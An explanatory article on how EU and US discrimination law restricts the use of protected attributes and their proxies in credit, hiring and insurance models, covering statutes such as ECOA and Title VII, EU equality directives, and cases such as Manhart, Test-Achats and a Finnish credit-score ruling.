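# Protected Attributes and Proxies in Credit, Hiring and Insurance Models: What EU and US Law Allows

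## What protected attributes, proxies and tabular models are

Many banks, employers and insurers use statistical models to help them make decisions about people. A model works from a table in which each row is a person and each column is a feature, such as income, years in the last job or postcode. For past customers and employees, another column records the outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted, how the recruit performed or whether the driver made a claim. Training a model means searching for a rule that predicts this outcome from the other columns with as little error as possible. Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union restricts the use of certain facts about a person in such a rule, especially race and sex. However, other columns often carry part of the same information even though they don't mention race or sex.

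### From a row of features to a decision

Logistic regression is the simplest of the common models. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The x's are the applicant's features, the w's are weights learned from past cases, and p is the estimated probability of an outcome such as default. A sum of −2.2 gives a probability of about 10%. A feature that adds 0.7 to the sum roughly doubles the odds.

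Boosted trees produce a score by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is income below 30,000? is the account less than two years old?) that ends in a number. One tree predicts badly, so boosting fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees and neural networks on 3,030 tabular datasets, along with a pretrained "foundation" model on the smaller ones, and found that no type of model dominated. The choice of model matters for the law mostly because some models are easier to inspect. Anyone can read the weight on postcode in a logistic regression. In a few hundred trees, the influence of postcode is spread over many questions and depends on the answers to others, so an auditor has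 to change the postcode and see how the score changes.

A score becomes a decision when the firm attaches a rule to it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone whose estimated default risk is below 10%. The American online lending platform audited in the paper also sets the interest rate automatically. For hiring, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical linear model that scores CVs for a software engineering job on the applicant's degree subject and years of programming experience. An employer could then interview the highest scorers. A car insurer predicts claims, perhaps from mileage and working hours, and uses the prediction to set a premium, so its decision is a price and it need not refuse anyone.

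### Protected attributes, proxies and unaware models

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a law forbids discrimination in a given field. The list of protected attributes varies by field. According to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which governs creditors, also covers age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that EU legislation protects racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, but only racial or ethnic origin and sex in access to goods and services.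 The EU directives therefore protect age in employment but not in lending. They do not cover income or social background in any field.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, a postcode gives some information about ethnicity, and a degree from Wellesley, a women's college, strongly indicates sex. Proxies are very common under this broad definition, and calling a feature a proxy does not settle whether a firm may use it. Weerts and colleagues (2024) distinguish a feature's capacity to reveal the attribute from a model's use of that capacity. For example, a photograph of a face allows a good guess at skin colour, but not every system that processes photographs relies on that guess to anyone's disadvantage.

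An unaware model does not use the protected attribute as an input, either in training or in use. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) extends this requirement to the decision threshold, so a lender that used a race-blind score but set a separate cut-off for each race would not meet it. Computer scientists often call the idea "fairness through unawareness", and most of them consider it inadequate. The usual reason, given in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), is that features such as location still partly encode gender and ethnicity after an employer removes them from every CV.

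A model can recover a protected attribute that is missing from its data. Suppose that two groups default at different rates for reasons that no other column records. A model with access to group membership will put weight on it. If the lender deletes that column, the model's estimates will run too high for one group and too low for the other. Training then reduces this error by shifting weight onto remaining features that are more common in one group. These features need not match the group closely, because several signals that are nearly useless alone can add up to a reasonably good guess of group membership.

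Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, stresses that an algorithm uses proxies because they help with its prediction task, not out of any motive. If the law barred postcodes and women's colleges, she argues, the trained model would rely on other features that track race and sex, perhaps slightly less well, and if those were banned, it would rely on others.

The mechanism needs two conditions, though. The remaining features must track the group, and group membership must help predict the outcome beyond what those features contribute in their own right. Where income and payment history account for the whole difference in default between groups, deleting the group column leaves nothing to recover. Recovery is possible in principle almost everywhere, but how far the conditions hold has to be tested with data. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues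 (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. They examined whether unequal effects came from reconstructing an excluded characteristic, which they call "triangulation", or from the newer models' greater flexibility in fitting real relationships. In their summary for the economics site VoxEU, they report that flexibility was the main source.

### One lender, two postcodes

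A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. Each belongs to group A or B and lives in postcode U or V.

| Postcode | Group | Applicants | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | A | 400 | 5% |
| U | B | 100 | 10% |
| V | A | 100 | 7% |
| V | B | 400 | 12% |

Group B is the protected group. Most of its members live in V and most members of A live in U, so postcode is a proxy for group. Postcode also predicts default within each group, since residents of V default more often than residents of U. Group membership still predicts default among people with the same postcode. An unaware model, which omits group, can use only postcode to predict default for these applicants, so its weight on postcode will combine the two influences. The proxy effect is the part of that weight that arises because postcode stands in for group, and its size can be calculated from the table. The table can also be used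 to check approval rates against the American four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's.

### Two pairs of legal concepts

EU and US law both distinguish two kinds of discrimination. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), disparate treatment in US law corresponds to direct discrimination in Europe, and disparate impact corresponds to indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment and direct discrimination mean treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as when a police force refuses to hire women. Disparate impact and indirect discrimination involve a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. A police force that requires recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall excludes most women without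 mentioning sex, and the EU's Court of Justice treated such a rule as a matter of indirect discrimination in *Kalliri*.

EU and US law resemble each other partly because US law influenced EU law. The US Supreme Court developed the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v Duke Power* in 1971, when it held that an employment practice which excludes Black workers is unlawful, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) traces the doctrine's influence on EU law. One way it reached EU law was through Britain. According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), the decision impressed British politicians visiting the United States, who wrote the idea into the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975.

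The pairs do not match exactly, and the most important difference for models is over intent. Disparate treatment requires either a discriminatory purpose or an explicit classification by the protected attribute, while direct discrimination requires no bad motive. European courts have also extended direct discrimination to "inextricably linked" criteria, which are features so closely tied to the attribute that using one amounts to using the other. The standard example is pregnancy, which is tied to sex. An American firm that deletes the protected column and picks its features in good faith has therefore, on the usual reading, avoided disparate treatment, but a European firm that does the same may still be discriminating directly through a feature it kept.

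Machine-learning papers add to the confusion by commonly defining disparate treatment as any use of the attribute by the model. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) objects that the legal question is whether intent to discriminate motivated the decision, and that an algorithm has no intent. The objection is valid but limited, because people build models, and a court can examine a lender's deliberate choice to add race to one. Coots and colleagues take it as settled that doing so would be disparate treatment. The machine-learning definition is most misleading when someone selects a neutral feature in order to keep a group out, because it omits this case even though the law covers it.

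EU and US law also differ on justification. In the EU, only exceptions written into the law can excuse direct discrimination, but a firm can defend indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to reach it. In American disparate-impact cases about credit, courts have asked the lender to tie the practice to a legitimate objective. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only objective courts have accepted as sufficient. American claimants must first identify the specific practice that produces the disparity. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* finds no European equivalent of this requirement, which can be hard to meet when the practice is a model with thousands of inputs.

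In credit, the US concept of disparate impact and the EU concept of indirect discrimination have recently diverged. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued a final rule in April 2026 under which it will no longer apply disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on 29 October, according to Rouzer's announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The center represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund. EU law has not cut back its rules on indirect discrimination in this way.

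In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a separate constraint by governing whether a firm may hold the data at all. Its strictest protections cover "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A European lender therefore needs a legal ground for recording ethnicity before it can use that data to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, widens one such ground by letting providers and deployers of AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. American lenders face a narrower bar with a similar result, since the law forbids them to collect most protected characteristics from applicants for anything other than a mortgage.

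### Four uses of the same attribute

"Using race" or "using sex" can mean several things, and permission for one use does not imply permission for the others. The invented lender could use each applicant's group as an input to its decisions, so that two people who differ only in group receive different scores. It could instead use group membership only to train the model on historical loans, so that the finished model never receives it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, study such methods and argue that the finished model still treats the groups differently, though indirectly, when other features correlate with the group. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, examines a variant in which the model keeps the group column but the lender enters the same value for everyone when making decisions.

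To test a model, the lender compares its results for A and B afterwards, without changing it. This requires group labels or a substitute. The platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues used estimated group membership, which is a person's probability of belonging to each racial group, computed from surname and address by a standard method.

When a test finds a disparity, the lender might correct it by dropping a feature, choosing another model of similar accuracy, or setting a separate cut-off for each group. These remedies differ legally because separate cut-offs use the protected attribute in each individual decision, while choosing another model need not. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) makes the same distinction between methods that need protected data only during development and methods that need it for each person scored.

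Whether the lender may keep using postcode depends on what the law should examine, which is disputed. One option is to examine inputs. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test for each feature, meant to stop a model from systematically penalising qualified members of protected groups. Gillis doubts that examining inputs can work when correlations run throughout the data, which is a reason to examine results instead: who gets the loan, at what price, and how the loans turn out. American constitutional law has mostly examined purpose. On that approach, as Hellman describes it, postcode is a proxy for race only if someone uses it in order to select by race. A lender who adopted it because it predicts default has not used a proxy, however the loans are distributed between A and B.

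## Protected attributes that US law keeps out of models

Congress legislated field by field, so the rules on using age in a model differ for lenders, employers and insurers. In credit and hiring, federal statutes bar race, sex, religion and national origin as model inputs, with few exceptions. In insurance, the rules depend mostly on the state and the type of policy. The federal retreat from disparate impact in 2026 concerned neutral features and did not lift these bans.

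### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction on what regulators call a "prohibited basis". The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* lists these bases: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age (provided the applicant can legally sign a contract), income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under federal consumer credit law. The last protects conduct rather than a personal trait, and would rule out, for instance, a feature that penalised applicants for disputing errors in their credit reports.

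The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the list through Regulation B. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, or the applicant's refusal to state them. Modellers often add a column that marks which answers are missing, but lenders may not use such a column for these questions.

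According to the CFPB, the ban also covers discrimination because of the race of other residents in the neighbourhood where the collateral is located. A mortgage lender therefore cannot use the racial make-up of each postcode in its model to mark down homes in Black neighbourhoods. Using the postcode itself raises a separate question, because it is a neutral feature.

For some attributes the rules are more detailed:

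- **Marital status.** A lender must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, and it may not treat joint applicants differently because they are married, unmarried or likely to marry. It may consider marital status to work out its legal rights, for example where state law gives a spouse an interest in the house that secures the loan. Marital status can therefore appear in the loan file without being allowed in the score.
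- **Childbearing.** A lender may not use assumptions or aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to have children and lose income as a result. The rule makes no exception for accurate statistics.
- **Public assistance.** A scoring model may not use the fact that income comes from public assistance as a variable. A loan officer who assesses the application by hand may consider how long the applicant will remain eligible for the benefit, and whether the lender could seize the income after a default.
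- **National origin.** A lender may not use it, but may consider immigration status, and may distinguish a long-term permanent resident from a foreigner on a temporary student visa.

A lender that evaluates how reliable an applicant's public assistance income is must also look at the applicant's actual circumstances, not at statistics derived from a group. The same goes for pensions, alimony and part-time pay. This rule is difficult to follow with any trained model, because a weight learned from past borrowers is a statistic derived from a group. The CFPB allows lenders to avoid the problem by scoring the total income an applicant states without evaluating its components.

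All of this survived the 2026 amendment of Regulation B, which dropped disparate impact. In the amending rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reissued its official comment on scoring systems and kept this sentence: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The National Consumer Law Center, a critic of the rule, reads it the same way. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) says the Bureau left the lists of protected classes unchanged, except in one kind of programme.

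The Bureau's amendment tightened the ban for "special purpose credit programs", which lenders may run for people who would otherwise go without credit. For-profit lenders could formerly restrict these programmes to applicants of a particular race or sex, but since 21 July 2026 they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. American lenders thus ended the year freer to use neutral features, though with tighter limits on protected ones. If the courts strike down the amendment, the ban on explicit inputs will remain because it is much older.

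### The exception for age

Age is the one prohibited basis that a credit model may use as a predictor. The statute allows this only in a scoring system that is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB sets four conditions:

1. The lender, or whoever built the system, derived it from data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
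2. The purpose of the system is to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses on bad debts.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

The Bureau sets no timetable for revalidation, but it suggests methods such as checking the delinquency rate in each band of scores. A lender may buy a system built on other lenders' customers, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that validation, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still qualifies for others.

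Any system that fails one of the four conditions is legally a "judgmental system", however much computing it uses. A lender using such a system may consider age only as part of an individual assessment of something else, such as whether the applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid. It may not reject someone for being 60. In one of the CFPB's examples, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down, but might with a larger down payment or a shorter term.

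A system that meets the conditions still faces one limit. It may not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant, which means anyone aged 62 or over. The definition has two parts. The lender may not treat elderly applicants' age less favourably than its own experience warrants, and it may not treat it less favourably than that of the younger age group it favours most. In a scorecard that awards points for age, this gives a simple formula:

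points for 62 and over ≥ max(points the data support, highest points for any younger group)

Suppose a lender's data support 10 points for applicants under 30, 25 points for those from 30 to 49, 30 points for those from 50 to 61, and 22 points for those 62 and older. The lender may use the first three figures as they are, but it must raise the last to at least 30. If the data had supported 35 points for the oldest group, the lender would have to award 35. The second part of the definition stops an older applicant's age from counting against them even when older borrowers default more often. A 25-year-old has no such protection and can lose points for youth whenever the data support it.

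A lender cannot avoid the limit by training separate models for different ages. In one CFPB example, a lender uses one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. This system does not count as scoring the age of elderly applicants, because the second card covers a wide age range. A separate card for a narrower range that includes them, such as everyone over 55, would count, even if neither scorecard had an age column. The lender would then have to make sure that the split did not disadvantage elderly applicants as a class.

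These comments suit scorecards with fixed points better than they suit boosted trees, where the effect of age can depend on every other feature. A lender using trees would need to check that no applicant aged 62 or over would score higher with a younger age entered. The lender could ensure this by constraining the model so that the score never falls as age rises when all other features stay the same.

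### Mortgages

The Fair Housing Act adds two protected attributes when a home is involved: handicap and familial status, which essentially means having children under 18 at home. The U.S. Code's *§3605. Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023) covers these as well as race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It applies to loans for buying, building, improving, repairing or maintaining a dwelling, and to any loan secured on residential property. It therefore covers a home equity loan used to buy a car, but not an ordinary car loan.

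This list omits age and marital status, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers both and applies to the same loans, so a mortgage model has to satisfy both statutes. According to the NCLC, every state except Mississippi has at least one credit discrimination statute, and some of these protect more groups than federal law does.

### Hiring

Title VII prohibits employers from refusing to hire someone, or paying or treating them differently, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Business necessity can justify a neutral practice, but it is no defence to intentional discrimination, even if the employer's model is accurate. A claimant establishes a violation by showing that the attribute was "a motivating factor" in the practice, even if the employer also considered many other factors. Adding sex to a hiring model as one column out of 300 is therefore very risky, even if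 the other 299 largely determine the score. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of these attributes.

The main exception is the "bona fide occupational qualification", which allows an employer to select by religion, sex or national origin, but not by race or colour, where this is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of its particular business. For example, a theatre may cast a woman in a female role. The exception depends on what the job requires, so a gain in predictive accuracy does not satisfy it.

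Age discrimination in employment has its own statute, the *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967* (1967), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work. It protects people aged 40 or over, so federal law does not stop an employer from preferring applicants of 35 to applicants of 25, although some state laws do. The statute has an occupational qualification defence and lets employers rely on "reasonable factors other than age". It has no equivalent of the credit exception for statistically sound scoring, so a bank may score a 45-year-old's age when she applies for a loan but not when she applies for a job there.

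The defence is narrow for age too. In *Western Air Lines v Criswell* (1985), an airline wanted to retire its flight engineers at 60 for safety reasons. The Supreme Court required such an employer to show reason to believe that all or substantially all older workers could not do the job safely, or to show that testing them individually was impossible or highly impractical. Evidence that older engineers perform slightly worse on average would fall far short of that standard.

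Two more statutes restrict health data. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids discrimination against qualified people on the basis of disability. It also generally bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, so a model that screens CVs should not have that information. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers to base decisions on genetic information, including family medical history, and provides no occupational qualification defence.

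### Why a true average is not enough

The strongest argument for including a protected attribute is that it predicts the outcome. The Supreme Court considered a clear example in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Its mortality tables and its own records showed that the women would live a few years longer on average, so their pensions would cost more. It therefore required women to contribute 14.84% more to the pension fund than comparable men.

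Nobody disputed that women live longer than men on average, but the Court still found that the department had violated Title VII. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the statute protects individuals rather than classes. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man. They had taken home less pay throughout their careers because of their sex, and they would never receive the extra years of pension that were supposed to make up for it.

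The department replied that it had really based the charge on longevity and used sex only to estimate it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the department had used only sex to calculate the 14.84%. The same reasoning applies to a hiring model that receives a neutrally named score, such as "expected years of service", if an earlier model computed that score from the applicant's sex.

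Chief Justice Burger, joined by Justice Rehnquist, dissented on this point. He accepted that an employer may not turn women away from heavy labour because most women are less strong than most men, since an individual woman can prove that she is an exception. But he argued that nobody can prove in advance how long they will live, and that an employer should be free to use reliable group statistics where individual assessment is impossible. This serious objection applies well beyond pensions, since lenders do not know who will default, and employers do not know who will resign, when they make their decisions. If uncertainty about the individual were enough to justify using sex, almost any predictive model could use it.

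Stevens answered that employers often have to decide under this kind of uncertainty, and that Congress had ruled out classifying workers by sex to deal with it. Actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race and national origin, so the department's argument would justify classifying workers by those attributes too. He rejected the objection that equal contributions force men to subsidise women, because pooled insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy workers pay towards the medical costs of sick ones, and unmarried workers pay towards the pensions of married ones. Title VII does not allow an employer to defend discrimination by showing that one group costs more to employ. In *Arizona Governing Committee v Norris* (1983), the Court extended the ruling to employers' plans that took equal contributions but paid women a smaller monthly pension.

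### Insurance

The ruling in *Manhart* binds employers, not the insurance market. Stevens noted that an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy the largest pension available elsewhere. Burger found this odd because the insurers selling those pensions remained free to price by sex.

They remained free because Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that federal power over interstate commerce extended to insurance. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, under which a federal statute does not displace a state's insurance law unless the statute specifically relates to insurance.

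State laws commonly require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". To an actuary, the last phrase means charging different prices for equal risk. If two drivers each have expected claims of $800 a year and cost the same to serve, charging one $1,000 and the other $1,200 is unfair discrimination. If the second driver's expected claims are instead $1,000, the higher premium is fair, and charging both drivers the same is questionable. Under this definition, an insurer may use sex or age if claims differ between the groups. The extra 14.84% in Los Angeles was roughly fair in this actuarial sense but was still illegal discrimination under Title VII.

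A state that wants to keep an accurate predictor out of insurance prices therefore usually has to ban it expressly. State bans on using sex and age vary. California removed gender from car insurance pricing in January 2019, but its life insurers may still charge men and women different premiums. Michigan's car insurance reform, which took effect in 2020, also excludes sex. Hawaii's motor insurance statute bars rates based on race, sex, age or length of driving experience. Most states allow car insurers to use both sex and age, which is why premiums for teenage boys are so high in much of the country.

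The actuarial standard alone does not rule out pricing by race. American life insurers once charged Black customers more and defended the practice with mortality tables. Many states now explicitly prohibit this. California, for example, bars life insurers from charging a higher premium because of race alone. Section 1981, a federal civil rights statute dating from 1866, also provides some protection by giving everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. In *Moore v Liberty National* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed Black policyholders to sue under section 1981 over race-based life insurance premiums.

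The federal Affordable Care Act lets health insurers vary premiums for individuals and small employers only by age, tobacco use, location and whether the policy covers a family, so they may not price by sex. They may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest. Federal law also bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, but this ban does not cover life insurance.

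| Attribute | Credit | Mortgages | Hiring | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, colour | Barred | Barred | Barred, with no occupational exception | Barred by name in many states; section 1981 also applies |
| Religion, national origin | Barred | Barred | Barred, except as an occupational qualification | Varies by state |
| Sex | Barred | Barred | Barred, except as an occupational qualification | Allowed for cars in most states; barred in California, Hawaii and Michigan; barred in individual health cover |
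| Age | Allowed in sound scoring systems, but not against people of 62 or over | As for other credit | Barred against people of 40 or over, except as an occupational qualification | Usually allowed; barred for cars in Hawaii; capped in individual health cover |
| Marital status | Barred | Barred | Not listed in Title VII | Varies by state |
| Public assistance income | Barred as a scoring variable | Barred as a scoring variable | Not listed in Title VII | Varies by state |
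| Disability | Not listed in the credit statute | Barred | Barred for qualified applicants | Varies by state and type of policy |
| Children at home | Not listed, but no statistics on childbearing | Barred | Not listed in Title VII | Varies by state |
| Genetic information | Not listed in the credit statute | Not listed in the housing statute | Barred | Barred in health cover; varies by state elsewhere |

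## Protected attributes that EU law keeps out of models

The EU's equality directives, like the American statutes, cover certain attributes in certain fields, and they cover more attributes in employment than in lending and insurance. Data protection law adds further limits, and a new consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026.

### Which directive covers what

The directive with the widest reach is *Council Directive 2000/43/EC of 29 June 2000*, usually called the Racial Equality Directive. It forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment and in goods and services available to the public, which include lending. *Access to supply of goods and services, including housing*, part of a handbook on European non-discrimination law, notes that case law from national bodies suggests they include insurance too. A hiring, credit or insurance model that scores people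 lower because of a column for ethnic origin therefore discriminates directly, however accurate its statistics. Unlike Title VII, the directive lets states make an exception for jobs in which an ethnic characteristic is a genuine and determining requirement.

The directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. However, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) explains that nationality or country of birth can count, alongside other factors, in deciding whether someone has discriminated by ethnic origin. A lender that adds nationality to its model therefore still risks breaching the directive.

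The Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) protects religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Two separate directives cover sex discrimination, one in employment (2006/54) and one in goods and services (2004/113).

| Attribute | Hiring | Credit | Insurance | Special-category data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Barred (2000/43) | Barred (2000/43) | Barred (2000/43) | Yes |
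| Sex | Barred (2006/54) | Barred (2004/113) | Barred from individual prices (2004/113) | No |
| Religion or belief | Barred (2000/78) | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
| Disability | Barred (2000/78) | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, as health data |
| Age | Barred unless justified (2000/78) | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Sexual orientation | Barred (2000/78) | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

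"Not covered" means only that no equality directive applies. The bans on hiring also have exceptions for genuine occupational requirements.

Unlike the American statute on age at work, the European directive protects workers of every age, so an employer needs a justification even for preferring applicants of 35 to applicants of 25. But age also has the widest exception of any attribute, because states may allow differences of treatment that are appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy goal. In *Age Concern England* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) distinguished such aims from an employer's purely individual reasons, such as cutting costs or becoming more competitive. An employer that included age only because it made a hiring model more accurate would probably fail that test.

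### Sex in insurance prices

Directive 2004/113 originally let member states exempt insurers from its ban on pricing by sex. The ban applied to contracts concluded after 21 December 2007 and prohibited using sex in calculations in a way that led to different premiums or benefits for individuals. Under Article 5(2), states could permit proportionate differences where relevant, accurate and publicly available data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), every member state allowed pricing by sex in life insurance.

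Belgium kept the exception for life insurance only. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law. That court asked the CJEU whether Article 5(2) was valid. The CJEU answered on 1 March 2011 in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*.

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote on legislation, defended the exception. It doubted that men and women were in comparable situations in types of insurance where their risks differed. If their situations were not comparable, the principle of equal treatment, which allows different cases to be treated differently, let insurers charge them different prices.

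The CJEU replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the measure that draws the distinction. The directive's purpose was unisex pricing, and its preamble described the opt-out in Article 5(2) as an exemption from that rule. The directive therefore rested on the premise that men and women were comparable for insurance purposes. The legislature was free to introduce unisex prices gradually, with transitional periods or limited exceptions, but the opt-out had no end date and could have allowed unequal prices indefinitely. The Court held that this worked against the directive's aim and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbid sex discrimination and require equality between women and men. It declared the opt-out invalid from 21 December 2012.

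This reasoning is narrower than that of the US Supreme Court in *Manhart*, where Justice Stevens objected to treating an individual woman as the average woman. The CJEU relied on a contradiction within the directive and did not deny that women and men present different risks. Its Advocate General, Juliane Kokott, had argued more broadly that insurers use sex as a convenient substitute for things that are harder to record, such as how people live, and that convenience does not justify this. The Court's choice of the narrower ground matters for age and disability because EU law has never required equal insurance prices for those attributes, so there is no such rule for an exception to contradict.

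The European Commission read the ruling as applying only to new contracts. A contract counted as new if the customer accepted the offer on or after 21 December 2012, even if the insurer had made the offer earlier. An automatic renewal of an older policy did not count as new, so some long-running policies can still have prices that differ by sex.

Insurers may also still keep data on customers' sex. The Commission's guidelines allow them to use it in aggregate, for instance to calculate reserves, monitor the mix of customers or price reinsurance, as long as it does not change what an individual pays. They may also aim advertising at one sex. In life and health insurance, they may take sex into account when they interpret medical facts. For example, an insurer may charge a woman with a family history of breast cancer more than a woman without one, but it has no reason to charge a man more for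 the same family history, because his risk is very low. Pregnancy and maternity costs may not affect individual premiums. The Commission accepts features that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right", such as engine size in car insurance.

On pensions, EU law is roughly the reverse of US law after *Manhart* and *Norris*. Private insurers may not use sex-based mortality tables to price annuities, but Directive 2006/54 still allows some occupational schemes to pay men and women different benefits on actuarial grounds. The Commission considers that *Test-Achats* has no effect on those schemes.

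### Age and disability outside work

According to the Commission's guidelines, EU law does not regulate the use of age and disability as factors in insurance. The guidelines summarise a 2010 study of industry bodies, actuarial associations and public authorities. At least half of the respondents reported the use of age in car, life, health and travel insurance, and at least half reported the use of disability in life and health insurance. In mortgages and consumer credit, between 10% and 50% reported the use of age, and fewer than 10% reported the use of sex.

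The directives set minimum standards, so member states can add their own protections. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers age, disability, religion and sexual identity in private insurance. Insurers may differentiate by these attributes only if they follow recognised principles for calculating risk. German insurers may therefore keep age in their models, but they need actuarial evidence to justify using it.

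Finland has gone further. Section 8 of its Non-Discrimination Act prohibits discrimination on grounds including age and language. HelpAge, an organisation for older people, describes the list of grounds as open-ended and says stereotypes cannot justify different treatment. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal applied the Act to a credit score.

In this case, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase, relying on his age, sex, mother tongue and rural address. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the scoring system gave Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers. The applicant would have qualified if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*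 by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce its decision. Equinet also notes that the company had not assessed the man's own financial situation. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman later ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a person who had complained.

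EU law alone would have prohibited only part of this score. Directive 2004/113 forbade the points for sex, but no directive addressed age or language in lending. The case was simple because the company used almost nothing except group characteristics. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a lender may give age a small weight in a model based mostly on income and payment history.

The ombudsman's part in the case was important because few victims complain. The European Commission cites surveys in which 5% to 11% of people who had experienced discrimination reported it. New EU rules required states to strengthen their equality bodies by June 2026, including by empowering them to go to court. These rules extend the bodies' work to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but only in employment. EU law therefore still does not require any state to have a body that handles age discrimination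 in lending.

In July 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to extend protection on these four grounds to goods and services. Every member state must agree to it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, but later decided not to. Iraola Iribarren and Soler (2025) quote a spokesperson as saying that the directive would fill "a major gap". Italy, Germany and the Czech Republic still opposed it in June 2025 (Agence Europe, *Italy, Germany and Czech Republic still reject adoption of ‘anti-discrimination’ directive*). That November, three delegations still had general reservations, while a very large majority supported the text (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment*, 2025). According to EURoma, a Roma inclusion network, Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, planned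 to seek progress on the directive.

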